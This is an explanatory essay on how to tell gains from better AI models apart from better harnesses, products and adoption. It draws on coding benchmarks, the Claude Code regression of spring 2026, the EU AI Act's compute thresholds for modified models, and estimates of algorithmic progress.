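# Better models or better use of existing models: how AI progress is measured

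## What is the difference between improving a model and putting it to use?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes from developers building more capable models and from people finding better ways to use existing ones. A company may improve a product in either way, and often does both in one release. An improvement that customers notice is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of how much the underlying model has improved.

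The model in such a product is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the outputs its developers want. The weights then stay fixed whenever the model is used, which engineers call inference, until someone trains it again.

Customers rarely use a model on its own. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A model alone can only produce text, so a system that acts on a user's behalf needs software called a harness (many papers say "scaffold"). The harness sends the model its instructions, runs the commands that the model writes,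 keeps a record of what has happened and determines when to stop.

### A coding assistant, from training to adoption

When a programmer describes a bug to a coding assistant, the assistant reads the code, edits some files, runs the tests and returns a fix. Such an assistant can get better, or at least do more, at seven points.

| What improves | Do the weights change? | Who can do it | Main cost |
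|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining run | Yes | A large laboratory | Computing power |
| Better training methods or data | Yes | Mostly laboratories | Research staff, trial runs, data work |
| Post-training | Yes | A laboratory, or an outside firm that has the weights | Labour and a moderate amount of computing |
| More inference compute per answer | No | Laboratory, product firm or user | Higher running costs, longer waits |
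| Better harness | No | Anyone with access to the model | Engineers' time |
| Product that fits the work | No | Product firm, or the customer's own engineers | Software development |
| More programmers using it | No | Users and employers | Subscriptions, time to learn |

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a laboratory feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which few organisations can afford. A laboratory can also get a better model from the same amount of computing by cleaning the data or changing the training procedure. Developers publish little about how they train their most advanced models.

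Post-training further changes the weights of a pretrained network. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples of good work. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward, for instance for writing code that passes its tests. Post-training can be cheap. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, not counting the cost of pretraining.

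An outside firm can do the same if the original developer has published the weights. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in assistant, did this with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how it continued the pretraining on mostly code and then applied reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

At the remaining points, the weights stay the same. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and writing more steps uses more inference compute and usually gives a better result. Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, has a default effort level that the company chooses and the user can change with a typed command.

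Harnesses vary a good deal. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness's job into six parts: what the model observes, what stays in its context (the text it can consider at once), how the loop of steps runs, which actions the model may take, what the system stores, and how the system checks the work. A harness can still be very small. Mini-swe-agent is a free coding harness that its developers advertise as a 100-line program. It gives the model a single command-line tool, while other harnesses add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

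Integration means building a model into a product without changing its weights. For a coding assistant, much of this work is supplying information that the programmer did not type. Cursor compared requests from its own engineers with the tasks in public coding tests. The engineers' median request was 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public tests, but the median solution changed 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10. An assistant that can look up recent files and error logs is more likely to fulfill such a request, whichever model it runs on.

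Finally, adoption spreads the use of a system without changing the system itself. Economists call this diffusion and distinguish it from invention and innovation. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on the successor model Composer 2.5, subscriptions start at $20 a month. Some researchers measure changes made after pretraining by how much extra training compute would have brought the same benefit, which they call the compute-equivalent gain.

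### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial and the logic that scores it a grader. Coding benchmarks mostly use real bugs. The assistant receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and the grader then runs tests the assistant has not seen. To pass, a solution must make the failing tests succeed without breaking the others.

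A model cannot open a file or run a test by itself, so whoever runs such a benchmark has to put it in a harness, and the score reflects both. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026), a revised benchmark of 642 programming tasks, therefore reports results for systems, each defined as a model with its effort setting and harness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at its "xhigh" effort setting inside Claude Code, solved 99.4% of the tasks. Further down, the open model Kimi K3 scored 97.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. These scores do not establish which of those two models is better at programming, because Kimi ran in mini-swe-agent at maximum effort, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, at high effort, and the margins of error overlap. On many public leaderboards a reader cannot check for such differences because, as *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) points out, some entrants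 do not release their harness.

Scores also depend on the grading software. In the earlier version of SWE-Bench Pro, this software sometimes failed when an assistant had edited a file that the hidden tests also needed to change. Dan and colleagues count 44 runs that two models lost this way. After they repaired the software, they found no such losses, and the same fix from the same assistant went from fail to pass.

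Discussions of AI progress often cite two measures that combine many tasks. The time horizon, from the research organisation METR, is the length of task that a system would complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that this too is a result for a system, because METR uses a small set of practice tasks to pick a suitable harness for each model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the statistical method, which estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models on the same scale, so that two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

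### One observation, several causes

Suppose a software company finds that its assistant now fixes 400 bugs a month, up from 200 a year ago. The number of bugs fixed is the number attempted multiplied by the success rate. If programmers used to hand over 500 bugs a month and now hand over 1,000, with 40% fixed in both years, the whole increase comes from greater use. If they handed over 500 a month in both years and the success rate rose from 40% to 80%, the model may have improved, or the programmers may be handing over different bugs because they have learned which ones are worth delegating.

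To rule that out, the company can run last year's assistant and this year's on the same list of bugs. Any remaining gap must come from the system, and the company can look for the cause by changing one factor and holding everything else fixed. It can run the new model in the old harness at the old effort setting, and separately the old model in the new harness. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) likewise argue that model rankings are valid only when the harness is the same throughout. Engineers who skip this step learn little from a score, and in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe developers who see a combined result move by a few points and have no idea why.

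In Cursor's figures, the size of the gain from training depends heavily on the comparison. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public coding benchmark, Composer 2 scored 73.7% in Cursor's harness. Kimi K2.5, the model it started from, scored 65.1% in the same harness, so Cursor's training appears to have added 8.6 points. But Kimi's developer had reported 73.0% with its own set-up, only 0.7 points below Composer 2's score. The 8.6-point difference is the right measure of what the new weights added inside Cursor's product. A programmer deciding whether to switch from Kimi's set-up to Cursor's would care more about the 0.7-point difference.

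Claude Code provides a real case in which the puzzle ran backwards. In the spring of 2026 its users complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default effort from high to medium, because long waits made the program look frozen.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug that, in sessions left idle for more than an hour, kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, so that the assistant forgot why it was doing things.
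- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) noted that none of the three changes altered the models' weights. Programs that called the models directly, without Claude Code, were unaffected. Users still saw what looked like one broad decline, because each change reached different people at different times.

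Claude Code also got a new model, Opus 4.7, on April 16, so comparing the assistant before and after that date would mix the effects of the new model and the new instructions. Anthropic's engineers separated the two by removing lines from the instructions and rerunning their tests, a procedure known as ablation. On one test, the new instruction caused a 3% drop with both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. Anthropic's tests before the release had shown no loss, so whether a controlled comparison detects an effect depends on the tasks it includes.

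Chance also makes improvement harder to measure, because the same system may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses and found that the task, model and harness left about 65% of the variation between success and failure unexplained. They attribute the remainder to differences between runs. METR runs each task six times for this reason. A company that tests a system on ten bugs before an upgrade and ten after it learns very little about whether the upgrade helped.

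### Cases that fall in between

Even when we know whether a model's weights changed, it is not always clear whether the change counts as a better model or better use of an existing one. Cursor trained Composer 2 by reinforcement learning in simulated sessions of its own product, with the tools its harness provides. The training changed the weights and so produced a new model, but its purpose was to fit an existing open model to Cursor's software, which sounds more like integration.

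The line between improving a model and putting it to use can be thin, because training can move part of the harness's work into the model's weights. A long session eventually exceeds the amount of text a model can take in, and a common remedy is for the harness to request a summary with a separate prompt. Cursor instead trained Composer 2 to write its own summaries and rewarded those that led to good solutions. Cursor reports fewer errors and lower use of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

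One could test such a model outside the harness it was trained for. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports such a test for models fine-tuned to work in a harness called SWE-agent. Inside the harness, they beat the original models at writing pieces of code. Without it, the larger fine-tuned model did no better than the original, so the training had improved the fit with the harness more than the general skill. It is hard to say whether the same holds for Composer 2, because Cursor computed the Composer scores in its own harness.

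Another, older argument is about whether post-training adds abilities at all. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an Interconnects essay from the time of Claude 3.7, argues that post-training mostly draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining. It compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which teams start with a new chassis and engine and then gain a great deal of speed from aerodynamics. The essay reports that its author's team raised one small model's average score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. It accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

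Cursor offers some evidence that reinforcement learning does more than make a model more reliable at finding solutions already within its reach. If that were its only effect, the model's average result should rise while the best of several attempts stayed flat. For Composer 2, both rose. This evidence is only suggestive, because a solution that the original model would find once in a thousand tries would also look new in a test with fewer attempts.

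Gains from extra inference compute are similarly hard to credit. A user who turns up the effort setting doesn't change the weights, but the setting helps as much as it does because the developer trained the model to reason at length. Distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is hard to classify for a different reason. It improves the weaker model, and a company whose assistant runs on that model will see more bugs fixed. But Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art. To someone tracking the world's best systems, it looks more like the spread of an existing ability.

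## Does a new product built on an existing model count as technical progress?

People who disagree about this question often agree on the facts. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, many users took it for a breakthrough, but Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not. NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'* quotes him as saying that "in terms of underlying techniques, ChatGPT is not particularly innovative". According to Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?*, he pointed out that Google, Meta and half a dozen startups had very similar models.

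LeCun was judging the techniques, while users cared about what they could now do. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) uses a third standard, treating product development as a separate stage between the development of new methods and their spread through society.

### Only the model counts

One view is that AI advances only when someone trains a better model, and that a product merely lets people use what the model could already do. The Decoder made roughly this argument against ChatGPT's novelty. Google had invented the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and OpenAI had fine-tuned models on human feedback before ChatGPT. LeCun did credit the engineering, calling the product "well put together".

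LeCun's standard was stricter than the model-only view because he was looking for new techniques. A far better model trained with well-known methods and ten times the computing power would count as progress on the model-only view but not by his standard. He also worked for Meta, a competitor of OpenAI. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative.’*, noted that the remark looked like sour grapes in a week when Microsoft was reportedly about to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, and called it half the story.

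Counting only better models as technical progress dates that progress correctly. Suppose a laboratory finishes training a model in January and a startup builds a successful tool on it in October. A chart of what AI products can do will jump in October, although the model hasn't changed since January. A forecaster who takes the jump as a sign of models improving faster will expect too much of next year's models. Gains from better tools also run out, because once a tool gets everything it can from a model, further improvement requires another model.

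No one can yet tell everything a model can do by inspecting its weights. Researchers find out by giving the model instructions and tools, and some tools do part of the task. A model with a calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers without mistakes. The weights account for the decision to use the tool, but the calculator does the multiplication, so it would be strange to say that the calculator revealed an ability the model already had.

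Joining a calculator to a language model seems to add nothing to what machines can do, since calculators have multiplied large numbers for decades. This supports the model-only view. The same argument is less convincing for a coding harness that runs the tests, shows the model each failure and lets it try again, because neither the model nor the test software could have fixed the bug alone. A defender of the model-only view then has to specify how much outside help is normal. METR makes a choice of this kind when it picks a harness for each model it tests.

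### The whole system counts

Other people care only about what the model and software can do together. If a new harness lets a model complete tasks that no one could get it to complete before, they would say capability has grown, whether or not the weights changed. Customers mostly think this way. SWE-Bench Pro V2 reflects this view in practice by publishing scores for systems. The view also makes sense for safety, because someone who fears that AI will help criminals break into computers has the same reason to worry whether a new ability comes from training or from the harness.

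The condition "no one could get it to before" is hard to check. A firm that announces a better harness usually compares it with an ordinary one, and rarely with the best result a determined expert could have got from the old set-up. Before coding agents existed, a patient programmer could carry out by hand every step that a simple harness automates: paste a file into a chat window, copy the reply into an editor, run the tests and paste the error message back. Seen this way, the harness saved an hour of clerical work but did not make a new task possible.

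But hardly anyone would do this for a job with several hundred steps, and no one could do it for a thousand jobs at once. When the effort required falls far enough, people begin to do things they had never seriously considered, and it seems pedantic to insist that the ability was there before. I don't think there is a sharp line between making an existing ability easier to use and creating a new one.

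A more serious objection is that a harness can contain its designer's knowledge of the task. If an engineer writes out every step of a particular tax form, the system can fill in only that form. If this counted as growth in AI capability, so would every tax program of the past forty years. The usual remedy is to test the system on tasks the designer has not seen. Mini-swe-agent, the 100-line coding harness, would pass such a test easily because it contains nothing about any particular bug. So the system view is defensible for general harnesses, but much weaker for products that work only because a person has already solved the problem.

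### Products as a stage of their own

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* appeared in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world a great deal but did so gradually. They borrow from the theory of how innovations spread, and separate invention (new methods), innovation (useful products) and diffusion (adoption). Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, splits diffusion in two and gives each stage its own example, measure and obstacles:

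| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding, as researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare work with and without the tool | The last steps to a working product; unreliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
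| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

In a June 2026 review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Paul Ohm applies the scheme to his own field. A new version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. On this account, the tool counts as progress, but of a different kind from the model, and benchmarks won't measure it.

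Much of the work in the innovation stage is closing what Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability-reliability gap. A model may be able to do a task but fail too often for anyone to depend on it. *Lab vs. Life*, a discussion of the essay, quotes their judgement that this gap has been a major barrier to building useful agents. If an assistant books 90% of flights correctly and its errors are independent, it will book five flights without a mistake only 59% of the time, and the traveller will have to check every booking to find the mistakes. A travel company could add software that compares the dates and prices with the request before it pays. The model would be no better at booking flights, but the product might become worth using. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors have since proposed that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy,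 because reliability has lagged behind.

Judgments of GPT-5, released in 2025, depended on the standard people used. Many people were disappointed because they had expected a leap in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the release as a success and single out a switch that automatically chooses which model answers a question. OpenAI had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, for almost a year, but fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. The switch raised that share dramatically. Those users got better answers from a kind of model that paying customers could already use.

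*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that institutions may be slow to adopt AI. It mainly objects that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and tells us nothing about the technology. That is correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor write that they expect gradual effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they do not infer weak models from slow adoption. Part of the disagreement is over the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* also objects to the word, arguing that the future systems Narayanan and Kapoor describe would be close to human-level intelligence.

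The reply does more to weaken the idea that each stage has its own pace. The original essay discusses Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", which is that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. It claims that the lesson holds for methods but has never been close to true for products. Social media companies, for example, use general models to recommend posts, but the surrounding software can still run to a million lines of hand-written code. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counters that models now write much of that kind of software, and that Claude Code has written about 90% of its own code. If so, better models will also speed up product development.

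This weakens the separation between invention and innovation without removing it. The share of lines written does not show who decided what the program should do or who found out that it worked. Someone still has to learn what customers need. Narayanan and Kapoor think many limits on AI lie outside the technology, so better technical design cannot remove them. They acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

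A product that contains no new model at launch can still contribute to a better model later. Narayanan argues that models have learned most of what they can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which means that adoption feeds back into invention. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades. *Lab vs. Life* describes Waymo cars that gathered in a parking lot at night and honked at one another, a fault engineers were unlikely to discover before the cars were on the road.

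### The legal test for a modified model

EU regulators have to answer the narrower question of whether a firm that modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. The AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but it does not set out when modifying a model makes a firm a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply those conditions.

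Under the EU's AI Act, a firm that modifies an existing model in principle becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models). This is hard to judge case by case, so the European Commission adds an indicative test, under which the firm counts as a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

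When the firm does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, as is often the case, the Commission substitutes a fixed number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic in training. The number is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models.

A formula in the same document shows how demanding this is. For many language models, training compute is approximately

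C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. If a firm continues to train the same model in the same way, P does not change, so using a third of the compute means training on a third as much data. One of the Commission's examples is a small model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. A firm would have to train it on more than 12 trillion further tokens to cross the line.

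Useful modifications can take far less compute. OpenAI used less than 2% of GPT-3's training compute to turn it into InstructGPT, which was much better at following instructions. An outside firm that did the same today would fall far below the Commission's threshold. A firm that wrote a new harness would use no training compute. The Commission also leaves out the compute behind the stronger model in distillation, so a large gain from distillation may be counted as a small one.

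The threshold is therefore a poor measure of technical progress, but the European Commission did not design it for that purpose. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the high threshold exempts most firms that fine-tune models, and that a firm that crosses it has to document only its own changes. If the model carries systemic risk, however, the firm takes on the full set of additional duties. The Commission expected few modifications to meet the threshold in 2025 and described it as mainly forward-looking.

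The rules also depend on who makes the change. If the original developer continues to work on a model after the main pretraining run, the European Commission treats the result as the same model, however much it improves. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the developer's later work is "never a new model". The developer must still keep its documentation up to date and, if the model carries systemic risk, continue to assess that risk. A company that builds an unmodified model into a product usually becomes the provider of an AI system, for which the Act has separate rules.

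These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they describe how the Commission intends to enforce it, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. The guidelines may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. More recent guidance from the EU's AI Office, which CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises, links a firm's duties to how much it modifies a model and how much control it has over the resulting system.

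### Four products compared

Three questions help sort products. Did the weights change? Can the system do something that no one could previously get a system to do at any price, even by paying an expert to write the prompts and copy text back and forth? Or has an existing ability only become cheaper, easier to use or more common? The expert may operate the model but not solve the problem for it, because otherwise nothing a human can do would count as new.

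| Product | Did the weights change? | Something new at any price? | What became cheaper or easier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT at its launch | Yes, through fine-tuning | Probably little | Talking to a capable model |
| Code editor that uses an outside model | No | Rarely | Finding the right code and applying edits |
| Claude Code, apart from new models | No | Possibly, on long tasks | Running commands and tests |
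| Existing chatbot in office software | No | No | Moving text between programs |

In its launch announcement, OpenAI made modest technical claims for ChatGPT, describing it as a sibling of InstructGPT trained by the same method with slight differences in data collection. OpenAI started with a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training in early 2022 and changed its weights, so ChatGPT was more than a new interface. Still, developers who paid for access to OpenAI's earlier models could already get many similar answers with some effort.

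Under the model-only view, ChatGPT was a modest improvement by OpenAI, and much of its ability came from the earlier training run. The system view leads to a similar conclusion, unless conversation counts as a new ability. For anyone who thinks of progress in stages, ChatGPT was a major innovation because it turned a specialist's tool into something anyone could use for free. Its early popularity is weaker evidence of diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that its growth to 100 million users in about two months mostly reflects curious people trying it before they had time to change how they worked.

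Narayanan's example of an innovation is an AI code editor. When such an editor sends requests to another company's model, the model's weights stay the same, and a programmer could usually get the same help by pasting the right files into a chat window. The editor saves the programmer from having to find those files.

Cursor's editor fit this description less well after the company trained Composer 2 from the open model Kimi K2.5. Under the model-only view, Composer 2 counts as a new model, even if customers see the same editor as before. Under the EU's test, whether it counts would depend on whether Cursor's training used more than a third of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. The quality of the code Composer 2 writes would matter only if regulators looked beyond that indicative threshold and considered whether the model had changed significantly, which is the underlying principle.

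The disagreement is sharpest over Claude Code. Someone who counts only the model would have to say that nothing about the AI got worse in the spring of 2026, when changes to the harness and its settings made Claude Code less useful. Someone who counts the whole system sees that episode as good evidence for their view, because if a worse harness can reduce what the AI is able to do, a better one can increase it.

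On the model-only view, the ability never went away, because a programmer could still reach it by calling the models directly. That is a fair point, but it does not settle how to count a harness that is the first to make a task feasible. A programmer could have relayed the commands for a short bug fix by hand, so the gain there is mostly convenience, but the comparison with relaying by hand becomes artificial for a task with hundreds of steps.

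Microsoft's Copilot put OpenAI's models inside programs such as Word and Excel. A worker who asks it to summarise a document could have pasted that document into a chatbot instead, so there is not much progress here on either the model-only view or the system view. It could still count as progress under Narayanan and Kapoor's scheme, because people may end up using a tool that is built into the software they already work in. But they also warn that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give a million employees a new feature in a day, but it will take much longer to find out whether they use it, and for what.

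## How do researchers separate larger training runs from better training methods?

When a product improves because its underlying model is better, the laboratory may have used more compute to train that model or used compute more efficiently. Usually it has done both, and laboratories seldom publish enough for outsiders to tell how much each contributed. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the split from public data on hundreds of models, and a few have retrained old designs from scratch to check those estimates.

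### Effective compute

Researchers usually plot capability against training compute, on a scale where every tenfold increase in compute covers the same distance. If a laboratory trains a series of models by the same method and uses more compute for each, the results form a rising line. A better method moves the line to the left, because the laboratory can now reach the same capability with less compute. It can also use the same compute as before to reach a higher capability.

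Suppose a new method needs only a third of the compute for the same result. Training efficiency has then tripled, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP gets as far as a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have got with the old method. Researchers call the larger figure effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain in training efficiency

Growth rates multiply in the same way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year. If training efficiency grows 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, larger runs then account for 59% of the growth and better methods for 41%. If efficiency grows 10x a year, the shares swap. Which of the two matters more therefore depends on how fast training efficiency grows, and nobody knows that rate to within a factor of three.

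Most researchers call growth in training efficiency "algorithmic progress". This includes better data as well as new network designs and training procedures, because a model that learns more from each token needs less compute. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, prefers the term "software progress" in his February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, because "algorithmic" suggests designs and procedures but not data.

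### Following the cheapest model

Researchers can measure training efficiency by picking a level of capability, such as a benchmark score, and collecting every model that has reached it, with its release date and estimated training compute. They keep only the models that needed less compute than any earlier model and draw a line through those. If the line falls by a factor of three each year, efficiency at that level has grown 3x a year. They then repeat this for other levels and combine the results.

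Ho's essay compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model trained years later with about as much compute. The newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Ho uses the way MMLU scores rise with compute among OpenAI's older models to estimate how much more compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score. The result corresponds to a 2x to 5x gain in compute efficiency each year.

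With so few models at each level, one odd pair can produce an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Over a year, that pace would multiply efficiency by 5¹², or about 244 million. Ho treats such cases as outliers and looks at the median, but he trusts the method less because of them.

Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from the firm Artificial Analysis. The median estimate across capability levels was 16x a year. The 60x in the title is an average across those levels, weighted by his own judgement. For the following year he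 expected about 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

Some readers of the full post thought these rates were too high. Later models are more likely to have been trained specifically for the benchmarks, or on data that includes the benchmark questions. Such a model reaches the chosen score with less compute, but it is less capable than the earlier model it appears to match.

### Fitting a statistical model

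The other approach uses all the models at once. Researchers write an equation that links performance to compute and release date, then find the coefficients that best fit the data.

The best-known estimate of this kind is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024 and which measured how well models predict text. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Many forecasts take their figure of "about 3x a year" from this estimate. The figure describes pretraining up to 2023, and a later calculation with updated data widened its interval to between 1.5x and 64x.

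In December 2025 Ho and colleagues tried again with the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their equation is

C = k × log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the method. To find k, they looked at families of models that share one training recipe, so that compute is the main thing that differs within a family. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168.

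With k fixed at 0.168, each other model's b can be calculated from its capability and compute. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Tracking the models with the highest b at each date, which are not necessarily the most capable, gives a factor of about 9.

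The result depends heavily on k, which measures how much extra compute improves capability. When k is lower, the equation attributes more of the observed improvement to better methods. Using only Llama 2 gives 4x a year, and using only Llama 3.1, which has a lower k, gives 20x. Ho and colleagues found no good reason for the difference and kept all three model families, which leaves a range from 1x to 50x.

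In his essay, Ho surveys this literature and gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He adds that his answer might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x–64x (95%, updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining; k from three Llama families | 6x | 1x–50x |
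| Scher, 2025 | Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16x or 60x | 2x–200x (80%, his forecast) |
| Ho's essay, 2026 | Judgement, including post-training | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |

### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher's figures are the highest partly because they measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. Forecasting the best future models requires estimating how much further a laboratory can get with the largest training runs. Catch-up seems to be faster in practice, although the two rates are equal in the standard picture, where better methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every level of capability.

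One reason is distillation, which helps weaker models catch up but cannot directly advance the state of the art. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute. The saving looks so large partly because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself.

A laboratory can also train a small model many times, adjusting the training method between runs. Its largest run is too expensive to repeat this way.

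The best data on this comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026). They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and divided each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, into four parts: training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own advantage, and factors specific to the model.

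A tenfold increase in compute raised a model's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, by 0.79. At equal compute, models from the last part of the period had log-odds about 0.69 higher than those from the first part. Matching that gain with the earlier methods would have taken 7.5x as much compute. Spread over the roughly 20 months between the middles of the two parts, this gives their estimate of shared progress, a little over 3x a year.

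The saving in compute was much larger for old capabilities. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score (15% after correcting for guesswork) fell 50-fold from early 2023. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, it fell almost 8,000-fold. But at the top of the range, they attribute 80–90% of performance to compute.

That last figure probably overstates the importance of compute. In their data, the training compute of the top model grew almost 5,000-fold, whereas at 5x a year it would have grown about 15-fold in 20 months. Their comparison starts from Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a stronger model, in March 2023. Starting from a later, weaker model leaves more growth to attribute to compute. The contrast between small and large models is more convincing, because the 50-fold saving does not depend on which model was best in 2023.

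### When scaling up looks like invention

At 10x a year, methods would have improved a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe, since the two models are not very different in design. Either the estimates are wrong, or they include something besides new algorithms.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000x total gain that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. The researchers retrained a small modern transformer with one component at a time swapped for its older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than two. The researchers also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models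 used before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined advantage of 21.7x over the LSTM, but the measured advantage was only 7.9x because the improvements overlap.

They then trained both designs at several sizes. Ho reports that in the first version of their results, the transformer was 6.3x as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A revised version gives 7.9x and 29x at two levels of prediction error. The transformer's line on the graph is therefore steeper than the LSTM's, so a single factor cannot describe its advantage.

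This matters because training runs kept growing. If a laboratory adopted the transformer in 2018 and for seven years only made its training runs larger, its efficiency measured against the LSTM would rise every year, even though nobody there had invented anything. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes this as mistaking the growing advantage of one old algorithm for a series of new ones.

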